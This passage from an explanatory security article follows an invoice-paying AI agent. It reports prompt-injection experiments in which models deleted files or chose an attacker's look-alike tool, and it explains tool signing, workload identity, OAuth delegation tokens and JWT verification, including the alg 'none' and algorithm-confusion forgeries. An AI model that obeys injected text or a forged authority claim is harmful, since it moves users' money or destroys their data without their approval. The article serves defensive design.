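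An attacker doesn't have to claim authority, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the files in 69.3% of trials when the instruction appeared as the third item in a dull list of tasks. In a related experiment, the memory held a casual request from a colleague, who gave a reason (the folder contained old scratch files) but mentioned no role or permission. Each of the ten models tested carried it out in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Two of them were Claude models that had never obeyed the forged official record in the same set-up.

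Leong points out that carrying out a polite request breaks no rule when the system prompt allows deletion and no record forbids it. But the models couldn't verify the colleague any better than they could verify the supposed official. They seem to have reacted to how suspicious the request sounded rather than checking who had made it.

GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern, refusing every record with headings such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" and "OVERRIDE". It made the call in 80.7% of trials when a polite maintenance notice described the clean-up as "pre-approved through normal operational channels", and in 84% when a calm request mentioned no authority. The vendor of Alice's payment tool also used the word "pre-approved", and its wording would also sound like routine business.

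Asking a model to be suspicious can also make it distrust harmless records. When Leong told the models to inspect a memory record before acting, most of them stopped obeying the forged one. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also described a harmless maintenance note as untrustworthy or impossible to verify in all 150 trials. The results also depended heavily on the exact instruction. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one version and in all 150 with another that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request.

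Good results may not last either, because a provider can change what runs behind a model's name. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 16 of 74 trials on one server configuration and in 1 of 126 on another, with the same system prompt and type of attack. A company that relied only on the model's judgement to protect its money would have to keep testing its agent.

### Newer models

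Most of the models in these studies already have successors, and resistance to prompt injection has improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially against prompt injection. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 models with attacks from a model it had trained to find weaknesses. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded in the August results. Attacks hidden in emails, web pages, files and tool results succeeded more often, at rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

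These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they do not give the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach. Still, sending another invoice costs a fraudster almost nothing. VentureBeat describes results for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, that varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

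OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Injection tests also cover only half of the problem that *SudoBench* poses, because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score against attackers without doing any legitimate work, such as paying an invoice.

A more resistant model helps Alice's company by proposing fewer bad payments for the broker to stop. The company will still need the broker, because even a 3% success rate is a lot when each successful attack can send €4,200 to a stranger. Google DeepMind took a similar view of its own models in 2025, and expected robustness to indirect injection to require defences at every layer, from the model's ability to recognise an attack, through the application, to the hardware (The Hacker News, 2025).

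## What signing a tool description or document proves

Anyone could have written the texts in Alice's case, so an obvious remedy is to have their authors sign them. The payment tool's vendor would sign the tool's description, the supplier would sign its invoices, and ordinary software would check the signatures before the model read anything.

A valid signature on the tool description would show that the vendor signed this exact text, provided the company has the vendor's real public key and the vendor has kept the private key secret. It wouldn't show that the tool is harmless or that its description is accurate. Someone would have to inspect the tool to find that out. The signature also wouldn't show that Alice may use the tool to pay this invoice, which depends on the company's policy.

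### ETDI: approving one version of a tool

MCP delivers tool definitions unsigned. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes extending MCP with an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface to counter two attacks.

They call the first attack tool poisoning, a term other researchers use for instructions hidden in a description. Here it means passing off a malicious tool as a trusted one. In their example, an attacker copies a document scanner's name, description and parameters, and lists the same company as the provider. A user who picks the wrong entry sends every scanned document to the attacker. In the other attack, the rug pull, a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. For instance, a wallpaper tool starts uploading the user's financial documents some weeks later.

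With ETDI, a tool goes through these steps:

1. The provider signs the whole definition, which includes the description, the parameters, a version number and the permissions the tool needs.
2. The client verifies the signature with the public key of the provider named in the definition, and rejects the tool if this fails.
3. If the user has never approved the tool, the client asks for approval.
4. If the user approved an earlier version, the client asks again. If the version number is the same, the client compares the definition's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does, with the one it stored. It asks again if they differ.
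5. The client stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

The copied scanner fails at step 2 because the attacker cannot sign as the real provider. A rewritten description triggers a new approval request at step 4, even if the provider keeps the old version number.

The wallpaper tool is harder to catch because its provider changes the code on the server and leaves the definition alone, so the signature and the hash remain valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. But that hash also stays the same if the tool secretly uploads documents without changing its requests or replies, which it can do.

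A hash of the tool's code would detect more changes. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, ties an agent's certificate to a hash of all its tools, so changing a tool invalidates the certificate. The hash covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the public name, version and interface of closed-source ones. Alice's company could probably hash only those three details for a payment tool that runs on the vendor's server.

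*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends verifying signatures both when the client loads a tool and when it calls the tool.

Bhatt and colleagues don't treat a valid signature as permission. The fuller version of their design adds a separate policy engine, which does much the same job as the broker. It receives the tool's identity, the action, the resource and context such as the user and the time, and it can refuse a call even when the tool's definition has passed every check.

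### MCPS: signing what the model reads

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) describes a broader security layer for MCP that also signs every message. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted it in March as an individual proposal without IETF endorsement and revised it in August.

The signature on a tool covers its name, description and input parameters and, optionally, the web address of its author. Sharif includes the description because attackers mostly hide their instructions there, and a hash of the parameters alone would miss them. When a client connects to a server, it does the following:

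1. It verifies the signature and checks that the author's credential belongs to the right web address.
2. If the signature covers the author's address, the client compares this with the address of the server offering the tool. This can expose a server that passes on somebody else's signed tool without authorisation.
3. It compares the tool's hash with the one it has stored for that server and tool name. If it has none, it stores the new one.
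4. If the hash has changed, the client alerts the user, rejects the tool or accepts the change, depending on its settings.

The draft defines trust levels from 0 to 4. When a tool changes, clients at levels 1 and 2 alert the user by default. Clients at levels 3 and 4, where tools must be signed, reject the changed tool.

Storing the first hash without comparing it to anything is called trust on first use. It reveals later changes but offers no protection if the description was bad from the start. If the vendor called the payment tool "pre-approved" in the first version, the client would store that version and never flag it.

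The hash also leaves out a tool's annotations, such as the label marking it as read-only. A server could therefore change that label without triggering the alarm in step 4.

| Attack | With ETDI | With MCPS |
|---|---|---|
| A copied tool falsely names a trusted provider | Fails if the client has the real provider's key | Fails if the client insists on credentials from an issuer it trusts |
| The description changes after approval | The client asks the user again | The client alerts the user or rejects the tool by default |
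| The code changes but the description does not | The client notices only if the API contract changes | The client does not notice |
| A malicious publisher signs with its own valid key | Succeeds if the user approves the tool | Succeeds if the client trusts the publisher |
| Someone steals the provider's key | Succeeds at least until someone revokes the key | Succeeds at least until someone revokes the key |

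Asking the user again only helps if the user can see what the model will read. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes text in a properly registered tool that reaches the model but does not appear on the approval screen. A signature over that description would still be valid. People who have to approve every corrected typo may also stop reading what they approve.

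### Signed and still false

Sharif warns that a malicious server operator can sign their own poisoned tool, and that software should not treat a valid signature as evidence of safety. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this case using tools with hidden code, including a text-recognition tool that keeps a salary sheet from one call and sends it out with the next invoice. Every release had a valid signature and did the job it advertised. When the client relied only on the signature and a stored publisher key, 114 of 153 attack runs leaked data. The tools leaked it in 108 of those runs, and the agent itself forwarded it in the other six. The researchers wrote the malicious tools themselves, so these numbers do not measure how common such tools are.

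A description can also be wrong without malice. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.9%, and in at least one tool on 35% of the servers. One tool that submits orders to a currency exchange is described as requiring the user's explicit approval before each order, but its code submits the order without that approval.

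The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the method wrongly flagged 8 of 203 accurate descriptions in a sample the researchers checked by hand. At that rate, roughly 600 of the 1,907 would be false alarms, and about 7% of all the tools would have a real mismatch. Publishers could still sign many inaccurate descriptions in good faith.

### The right name from the wrong provider

An agent can use several MCP servers at once, but MCP requires tool names to be unique only within each server. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) studies what it calls provider misbinding, where a request meant for one provider's tool goes to an attacker's tool instead. In the experiment, the attacker runs one of the connected servers but has no access to the model, the honest server or the network.

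The honest tool fetched a dataset and stored it where the user asked. The researchers gave the attacker's tool either the same name or an unrelated one, and parameters that either suited the task or didn't. They also used three kinds of description:

- An unrelated description was about a different task.
- A copied description repeated the honest tool's description word for word.
- An authority-enhanced description kept the same task but added claims of approval and security, for example that the tool was "enterprise-approved" or officially verified.

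This gave twelve conditions. In each condition, each of five models received ten wordings of the request five times, for 50 trials per model. The table shows the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool when that tool's parameters suited the task.

| Name | Description | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
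| Unrelated | Copied | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unrelated | Authority-enhanced | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |
| Same | Unrelated | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Same | Copied | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Same | Authority-enhanced | 26% | 100% | 70% | 96% | 100% |

The models rarely chose the attacker's tool when its parameters were unsuitable. The main exceptions were DeepSeek V3 (56%) and Qwen3.7 Max (18%) when the tool had the same name and an authority-enhanced description.

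A random choice between two tools that look alike would favour the attacker only half the time, so some other detail, perhaps the order of the tools in the list, probably contributed to the results of 100%. Either way, the models had no reliable way to tell the providers apart. Although five of the ten wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, three models still chose the attacker's copy every time.

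Claims of authority made the clearest difference when the attacker's tool had an unrelated name. The models chose that tool in 4% of trials on average when its description was copied, and in 23% when the description also claimed approval. The exact rates depend on the setup, though. When the researchers repeated the test with claimed approval using five unrelated names, GPT-5.4's average rose from 4% to 25%.

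Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user what to do. It did so in 94% of trials when both the name and the description were copies. Asking is safer than silently picking a tool, but the user needs to know who provides each tool to choose between two identical entries.

Signatures alone would not solve this, because the attacker can sign the tool under their own name. With MCPS, the client would store the attacker's hash under the attacker's own web address, and both tools would pass verification. The client also has to check that the verified provider is the one it expects. Alice's company could list the tools its agent may use, each with its provider, and have the client refuse all others. If the client only showed the model the provider's verified name, the model might ignore it, as it might any other source label.

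Anbiaee and colleagues recommend binding tools to verified providers in addition to authorisation and user consent. Even a tool from the right provider still needs permission to make a particular payment. Their experiment covered only one task and did not test provider binding.

### A signed invoice

Suppose the supplier signs its invoices, and Alice's company obtained the supplier's public key when the two began doing business. If the fraudster added the false note to a genuine invoice, the signature would no longer match, and if they wrote the whole invoice, they could not sign it as the supplier. The company's software could stop the invoice in either case before the model read it. The software would also have to reject unsigned invoices in this supplier's name, or the fraudster could leave the signature off.

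But the supplier might have written the note itself. A valid signature would then be good evidence that the supplier wants its money in the new account, which is for the supplier to decide. It would not show that the finance director had approved the account, because the supplier would only be reporting the director's decision. The supplier could be mistaken, or one of its employees could be diverting payments to their own account. Similarly, if the supplier signed an invoice for €42,000, the signature would not change how much the company owed.

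The finance director's approval would also be a signed text, and the software would verify it the same way. It has authority because the company's policy names the director as the person who approves new accounts, and the broker has the director's key on record for that purpose. The supplier's key is on record only for the supplier's own statements, so it gives the supplier no authority over the company's bank account.

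### When signing is worth doing

A company that only wants to detect changes to a tool description doesn't need the vendor's signature. It can store a hash of the reviewed description and block the tool if a later description doesn't match. This takes little effort and works with the unsigned definitions that MCP servers already send.

When a tool description changes, the vendor's signature lets the company distinguish the vendor's own update from text inserted by someone who broke into the server, as long as the vendor keeps the signing key off that server. The signature also helps when a company gets its tools through a marketplace or connects its agent to servers run by several providers.

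Signing documents makes most sense for regular senders when a forged message could be expensive, such as suppliers sending bank details. The company needs to get each sender's key through a separate channel and decide beforehand how to handle a missing or invalid signature. A signature on a stranger's email is much less useful, because it shows only that the message came from whoever holds an unknown key.

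## Choosing the facts that count and writing them as claims

A signature shows who made a statement, but a company still has to decide which statements the broker needs and who should make them. For Alice's invoice, it can list every fact the payment might depend on and ask who can write each one.

| Fact | Where a false version could appear | May count if it comes from | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|---|
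| User | A name in an email or chat message | The company's login system | That system, once Alice has logged in |
| Agent | The name a program gives itself | The company's identity service for software | That service, once it has checked the running program |
| Supplier | The name on the invoice | The supplier register | Purchasing staff |
| Account | The number on the invoice | The supplier register, or an approval signed by the finance director | Purchasing staff, or the director |
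| Amount | The figure on the invoice | Alice's own request | Alice, while logged in |
| Stated reason | The note on the invoice, or the agent's explanation | Never counts | Anyone |

The table follows the rule that a fact may count towards permission only if the party entitled to decide it has recorded it where nobody else can change it. An approval typed on an invoice fails this test because the sender controls the invoice. Alice controls her login session, but she cannot use it to raise her payment limit because she isn't entitled to set that limit. The agent's explanation also fails because the model writes it after reading the invoice and may be repeating the approval typed there.

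The excluded facts are still useful. The name on the invoice helps the application find the supplier's record, and an account number that differs from the one in the register is a good reason to stop and ask. Untrusted text can safely make the broker stricter, because a fraudster can only use it to cause a refusal, though that is still a nuisance for honest suppliers.

### Identifying Alice and the agent

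Suppose Alice logs in with a password and a code from her phone. Many login systems use OpenID Connect, a standard for giving an application a signed statement that a particular person has logged in. Surapani and colleagues warn against mistaking this statement for permission to act.

The agent has no phone, and a password stored in its settings would work for anyone who copied it. An agent also seems to need a credential before it can ask for one, which Surapani and colleagues call the bootstrap paradox. They solve this by separating the identity of the running program from the permission to act. The program gets its identity when it starts, but it gets permission only after the system has evaluated the user, the policy and the requested call.

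A running program's identity is called a workload identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE uses attestation, which here means that one program checks the properties of another from the outside. For the invoice agent, this works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers the agent's ID together with the properties its process should have, such as the account it runs under and the hash of its program file.
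2. A SPIRE service on the agent's machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on.
3. The agent's process asks this local service for an identity, without sending a password.
4. The local service finds out from the operating system which process is asking, and looks up its properties.
5. If these match the registration, the process receives a short-lived certificate containing its ID, and a private key to go with it.

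Because the local service gets its information from the operating system, the agent cannot pass itself off as another program just by giving a different name. But the check covers only the program, so the invoice agent would pass it both before and after reading the false note. If an outside provider runs the model on its own servers, the check doesn't cover the model.

### A token for one payment

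The company's login system can now act as the issuer and sign a credential for this payment. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of claims written in JSON, which is a text format made up of named fields. The payload, the part that holds the claims, could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent"
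  },
  "aud": "payment-broker",
  "exp": 1796637900,
  "jti": "pay-7f3c2a91",
  "cnf": {
    "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"
  },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "supplier_payment",
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "locations": ["payments.company.example"],
      "identifier": "supplier-2047",
      "maximumAmount": {
        "currency": "EUR",
        "amount": "4200.00"
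      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The names `iss`, `sub`, `aud`, `exp` and `jti` come from the IETF's *JSON Web Token (JWT)* standard, and later standards added the others.

- `iss` is the issuer. Anyone can type this name, so the broker verifies the signature with the key it already has on record for the login system.
- `sub` is the subject, the person whose authority the agent is using.
- `act` is the actor, the party using that authority. It contains the agent's SPIFFE ID.
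- `aud` is the audience. Any service other than the payment broker should reject the token.
- `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one is 10:05 UTC on 7 December 2026, five minutes after the issuer signed the token.
- `jti` is the token's own ID. The broker can record it and refuse a second payment with the same token.
- `cnf`, short for confirmation, contains a hash of the agent's public key. The agent has to prove that it holds the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the token is not enough.
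- `authorization_details` describes the permission, which is to start a payment to supplier 2047 of at most €4,200 through the company's payment service.

The token deliberately contains no account number. The broker looks up the account under `supplier-2047` in the register, so the number on the invoice cannot change where the money goes. This makes the register a target, because a fraudster who persuaded an employee to change the supplier's record would get the money with a valid token. Including the account number in the token would protect against a change to the register after the issuer signed, but not against an earlier one.

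### Acting for Alice or as Alice

In OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving applications limited access to a service, the issuer is called an authorisation server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how an application can trade existing tokens for a new one. The agent's application would send a subject token that identifies Alice and an actor token that identifies the agent. If the server accepts both, it can issue a delegation token like the one above, with Alice in `sub` and the agent in `act`.

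If the application sends only Alice's token, the new token identifies Alice alone, and the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. This is called impersonation. It is still much safer than giving the agent Alice's password, because the server can restrict the token to certain actions, a short period or a single use. Impersonation also suits older services that recognise only human users.

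For payments, delegation seems clearly better. The company can set a lower limit for the agent than for Alice, or block the agent without locking her out. The payment records would also show which transfers the agent made.

The server still has to establish that this agent may act for Alice. Her token can carry a claim called `may_act`, which identifies a party allowed to act for her. The server should also authenticate the application making the exchange. Jones and colleagues point out that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. The exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one, so if the company cancels Alice's token a minute later, the agent's token may well stay valid until it expires. This is one reason to give the agent's token a lifetime of only five minutes.

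Companies that accept tokens from several issuers may find that each issuer represents the agent differently. McGuinness (2026) attributes this to the lack of consistent rules for the `act` claim and proposes a set in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

### Why "payments" is too broad

OAuth tokens usually express their scope as a list of short labels. A token labelled "payments" would let the agent pay any supplier any amount until the token expired, so it would authorise the fraudster's payment as well as the real one. Finer labels would hardly help, since the company would need one for every combination of supplier and amount.

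*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, introduced the `authorization_details` field to express permissions such as a transfer of €45 to one particular merchant. Every entry in the field has a `type`, which determines the other fields it may contain, and the server must refuse an entry with an unknown type or an unknown field. If the `supplier_payment` type at Alice's company has no field for an account number, the server will reject a request that includes one the agent copied from the invoice.

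Developers have to be careful about combining permissions, because an entry allows every combination of its values. An entry with the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" allows an application to read and write both. An application that should only read contacts and only write photos needs two entries.

The agent's application requests these details, so a signature on them is worth little unless someone compares them with what Alice wanted. If a fraudster changed the invoice to €42,000 and the agent requested a token for that amount, an issuer that signed whatever it received would turn the fraudster's figure into a signed claim. Under the standard, the server uses the requested details to ask the user for consent, and it may grant less than the application requested. Alice should see the supplier and the amount on a page from the login system. If she saw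 them only in the agent's chat window, she would be relying on text the model wrote.

Consent is harder when the request is as vague as paying all of this month's invoices. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) splits a similar task, planning a holiday, into two stages. The agents first get tokens that let them hold flights and hotel rooms but not pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, new tokens let the agents spend specific amounts. Alice's agent could likewise prepare a list of payments and get permission to make them only after she approves it.

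Even a precise permission can be incomplete. A limit of €4,200 does not settle whether the agent may pay that amount twice. In the example, the broker can prevent a second payment by accepting each `jti` only once, but Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of several permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

The standard also leaves the meaning of most fields to each service. It doesn't define `maximumAmount`, which is invented for this example, or give a general way to tell whether one set of details is narrower than another. Zehavi (2026) adds in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that applications have no standard way to look up what a type requires, so developers have to agree on this separately.

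### Agentic JWT and the agent's configuration

The token identifies the agent but contains nothing about its current instructions or tools. Somebody could rewrite its system prompt, and it might still receive the same token. Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes including a hash of the agent's configuration. The current version of the protocol, described by Goswami (2026), in *Secure Intent Protocol*, is an Internet-Draft that expires on 29 December. It works like this:

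1. The company registers the agent's system prompt, tool definitions, model name and settings with the authorisation server, which computes a hash of them.
2. When the agent needs a token, a library inside its application computes the hash again from the running agent and sends it to the server.
3. If the two hashes differ, the server refuses, and the company has to register the new configuration.
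4. If they match, the server issues an intent token, which normally lasts five minutes. It contains the hash, the agent's ID and public key, the permitted scopes and, if the company uses this option, the current step of a registered workflow.

Like the stored hashes in MCPS, this catches a tool description that changes after registration but not one that was misleading from the start.

The workflow option could require an approval step before a payment. The server would refuse to issue a payment token if the approval was missing from the list of completed steps. But the application supplies that list in its request, so a compromised application could report an approval that never happened. The broker would therefore still have to check the finance director's signature.

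A matching hash is evidence that the configuration has stayed the same, but the hash covers only the model's name and, by default, leaves out the tools' code. The model behind the name or the tools' code could therefore change without changing the hash.

The hash shows even less about what the agent will do. It doesn't cover the invoice, so an agent that has just accepted the false note has the same hash as one that has never seen it. The same configuration can also produce different outputs on different runs. Goswami's *Secure Intent Protocol* (2025), an earlier version of the draft, explicitly excludes model non-determinism and language model safety from its scope. Many applications also change their prompts while running, by inserting user input or tool results into a template. Goswami acknowledges that these legitimate changes are hard to distinguish from prompt injection, and has not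 yet tested the proposed solution across a range of real situations.

The hash is weaker evidence of identity than SPIRE's check because the application computes the hash itself. A modified application could send the registered hash, which isn't secret because every intent token contains it. Goswami therefore also requires the application's ordinary credentials and offers attestation by secure hardware as an option. Goswami reports that a prototype blocked all the attacks in its tests, but leaves the full results to a later paper.

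The word "intent" also overstates what the token records about Alice's payment. In the current draft, `sub` identifies the agent, and none of the defined claims identifies the user. A workflow step called "pay supplier" doesn't specify the supplier or the amount. The company would have to add Alice's identity and the `authorization_details` from the earlier example. The hash would then be a useful extra check on changes to the agent.

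### Who the agent is and what it may do

Some credentials establish who is calling, and the service looks up that caller's permissions in a list it keeps. Others, called capability credentials, contain the permissions themselves. Subramanian and Sengupta illustrate the difference with a grid that has a row for each resource and a column for each user. An access control list is one row, showing what everyone may do with a resource, while a capability view is one column, showing everything a user may do.

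| Credential | Whom it identifies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Login statement | Alice | Nothing by itself |
| SPIFFE certificate | The agent's process | Nothing by itself |
| Capability without an identity | Nobody | Up to €4,200 to supplier 2047, for whoever holds it |
| The example token | Alice and the agent | Up to €4,200 to supplier 2047, for this agent only |

Identity-based credentials make it easy to change permissions. If Alice moves to another department, the company removes her from the permission list, and the change applies to the next request. The weakness is that these general permissions don't depend on the agent's current task. An agent with standing permission to pay any supplier keeps that permission while it reads a fraudulent invoice, which is how it becomes a confused deputy.

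A capability can be limited to one task, so the agent has much less authority to misuse. Capabilities were Hardy's answer to the compiler problem. Subramanian and Sengupta consider them a better fit for large numbers of short-lived agents, since nobody has to add each agent to every service's list. But they consider it extremely hard or even impossible to cancel a token early if the service checks tokens without contacting anyone. The service can ask online whether each token is still valid, which takes time, or the issuer can make tokens expire after a few minutes.

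An issuer can combine the two approaches by tying a capability to an identity. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, a service can send the agent a random string to sign, then verify the signature with the public key of the agent that the token identifies. The `cnf` claim in the example token allows a similar check.

The broker can also require both the token and the current policy to allow a payment. Suppose the company lowers Alice's limit to €3,000 at 10:02. Her agent's token still allows €4,200 for another three minutes, but the broker refuses the payment because the policy doesn't. Conversely, if the policy lets the agent pay any registered supplier and a fraudster manages to register as one, the broker refuses to pay the fraudster because the token covers only supplier 2047.

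## Signing, encrypting and binding the credential

A forged token could contain the same claims as the real token for Alice's payment, so the broker needs a signature to establish that the company's login system issued the token. The broker also needs to know that the invoice agent, rather than a thief, is presenting the token, which a private key held by the agent's application establishes. Encryption keeps the claims secret but establishes neither fact.

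### What the signature covers

A signed JWT uses the JSON Web Signature (JWS) format, which has three parts separated by full stops. The header names the signing algorithm (`alg`) and usually also the issuer's key (`kid`) and the type of token (`typ`). The payload contains the claims. The issuer computes the third part, the signature, from the other two, so any change to the header or the claims makes the signature invalid.

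The header and payload look scrambled because they are in base64url, an encoding that uses only characters safe in web addresses. Anyone can decode them without a key, so anyone with access to a program that handles the token, or to a log that stores it, can find out that Alice is about to pay supplier 2047 up to €4,200.

The signature also says nothing about who is presenting the token, since a copy has the same valid signature as the original.

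### What encryption adds

*JSON Web Encryption (JWE)* (Jones and Hildebrand, 2015) defines the matching format for encrypted content. To encrypt a token for the broker, the sender typically picks a random key, encrypts the content with it, and then encrypts that key with the broker's public key. The agent, its logs and any servers along the way receive only the encrypted text.

A JWE also lets the broker detect changes to the encrypted text but, unlike a signature, it doesn't prove who wrote the token. Whoever sends the token supplies the random key used for this check, so a token that a fraudster wrote in Alice's name would still decrypt without error.

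Some software has accepted such tokens. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) describes libraries that did not distinguish between decrypting a token successfully and verifying its signature, and others that decrypted a token but did not check the signature inside.

An issuer that needs both signing and encryption normally signs the token first and then encrypts it, which produces a nested JWT. If it encrypted first, an attacker could replace the outer signature with their own and appear to be the author of claims they could not read. Signing first also hides the signature from anyone who cannot decrypt the token.

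Encryption stops a thief from reading a copied token but not from using it, because the broker will decrypt the token as usual when the thief presents it.

According to Sheffer and colleagues, most authentication uses need only a signed token. HTTPS should already encrypt the connection to the broker, and in Alice's case the agent knows the supplier and the amount anyway. Encrypting the token is worthwhile when it contains something the agent or an intermediary should not see, such as a fraud score for the supplier or personal data about Alice.

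Encrypting the credential also has drawbacks. The company has to protect a decryption key, and intermediate servers can no longer use the claims to route requests. If the encryption library is flawed, an attacker may be able to work out the broker's private key by sending specially chosen tokens and observing the results. A small compressed token can expand until it exhausts the broker's memory, so Sheffer and colleagues recommend a size limit and mention that an existing library uses 250 KB. Even sound encryption often reveals the length of the content, which could distinguish an amount of €42,000 from one of €4,200 because it is one digit longer.

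A simpler way to hide the claims is to give the agent a random string as its token. The broker then sends the string to the issuer, which returns the claims. This is called token introspection, and it requires the issuer to be reachable for every request.

### Showing only some of the claims

Encryption hides claims from everyone except the recipient, while selective disclosure hides some of them from the recipient too. Suppose Alice's employee credential contains her name, department, home address and payment limit. The broker needs only her department and payment limit, but if the application deleted the other claims, the signature would no longer verify.

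SD-JWT, an IETF format, solves this with hashes. For each claim that may be hidden, the issuer combines the claim with a random value (a salt) and puts only the hash of the two into the signed payload. The issuer gives the claims and their salts to the application separately. The application sends the broker the signed payload, along with the claims it wants to reveal and their salts. The broker hashes each claim with its salt and looks for the result in the payload. If claims were hashed without salts, the broker could find a hidden payment limit by hashing every plausible amount.

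The application chooses what to reveal, so it could leave out a claim that counts against the request, such as a suspension of Alice's payment rights. The broker therefore has to list the claims it requires and refuse the request if any are missing. SD-JWT would add little to the example token, which contains only what the broker needs.

### Checking the token

The IETF published its best practices for JWTs as RFC 8725 in 2020. The revision by Sheffer and colleagues, still a draft in August 2026, adds attacks discovered since then, including the confusion of decryption with signature verification. Most of the failures in the following list come from their draft. The broker would check Alice's token in this order:

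1. Check the format. A JWT contains only letters, digits, dashes, underscores and full stops, and the broker should reject anything else. Some software verifies a token in one format and then reads its claims as if it were in another, which lets an attacker combine a valid signature with a forged payload.
2. Decrypt the token if the company uses encryption, and require a signed token inside. Otherwise, anyone with the broker's public key can write the claims.
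3. Fix the permitted algorithm from the company's own settings. If the token's header decides, an attacker can pick an algorithm that makes forgery easy.
4. Find the issuer's key in a list of trusted issuers. The token names its issuer and may give an address for downloading the key, but an attacker can fill in both. A broker that trusted any such address would check the attacker's signature with the attacker's key. It could also end up fetching private pages from inside the company's network.
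5. Verify the signature with that key. Without this step, anyone could change the supplier or the amount.
6. Check the token's type and audience. The login system may sign several kinds of token for several services. If the payment tool's vendor received a token meant for its own service, it could present that token to the broker, which would have to notice that it was the wrong recipient.
7. Check the expiry time. Otherwise, a token in an old log file would work indefinitely.
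8. Check for replay by looking up whether the broker has already accepted this `jti`. Otherwise, a second request could pay the same €4,200 again.
9. Check whether the issuer has revoked the token, meaning cancelled it before its expiry. Otherwise, the agent could still make a payment that Alice had called off.

Attackers have exploited step 3 in several ways. The `alg` value can be `none`, which means the token has no signature, and some libraries accepted such tokens as valid. Some developers then blocked the exact word `none`, but their software ignored case when it read the algorithm, so attackers could write `noNE` instead. Sheffer and colleagues recommend a list of permitted algorithms, which also excludes spellings the developers didn't anticipate.

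Another attack, which Tim McLean published in 2015, exploits the difference between two algorithms. With RS256, the issuer signs with a private key and the broker verifies with the public key. With HS256, both use the same secret key. An attacker who has only the issuer's public key can write a false token, set `alg` to HS256 and compute the authentication code using that key as the secret. A broker that trusts the `alg` header repeats the calculation with the same public key, gets the same result and accepts the forgery. The revised draft prevents this by requiring software to use each key with exactly one algorithm.

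In the replay check in step 8, the broker should record a token's ID (`jti`) only after verifying the signature. Otherwise, an attacker who guessed the ID could send a fake token and block the real one. The broker also has to look up and record the ID in a single operation, or two copies that arrive at the same moment might both pass. If several brokers share the work, they need a common record. Entries can be deleted once their tokens have expired.

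### Cancelling tokens and replacing keys

Suppose Alice approves the payment at 10:00 and notices a minute later that the supplier has sent the wrong invoice. Her token is valid for another four minutes, and its signature and expiry time will not change.

*Revoke a JWT Before It Expires* (Jovanović, 2026) describes this problem in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework. The framework accepts any correctly signed token until it expires, so changing a password does not lock out a thief who already has a token. One remedy is to combine short-lived access tokens with a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens and the issuer can revoke. Another is to store a version number for each user and compare it with the number in the token on every request. Raising the stored number cancels all of that user's earlier tokens.

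To cancel only Alice's payment, the issuer can put the token's `jti` on a list that the broker checks, or report the token as inactive when the broker queries its status. Either method adds a lookup and another service that can fail. That seems worthwhile for a payment of €4,200, but a short token lifetime may be enough for an agent that reads hundreds of harmless files a minute.

Revoking individual tokens doesn't help if someone steals the issuer's private key, because the thief can keep signing new ones. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from NIST's September guidelines in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

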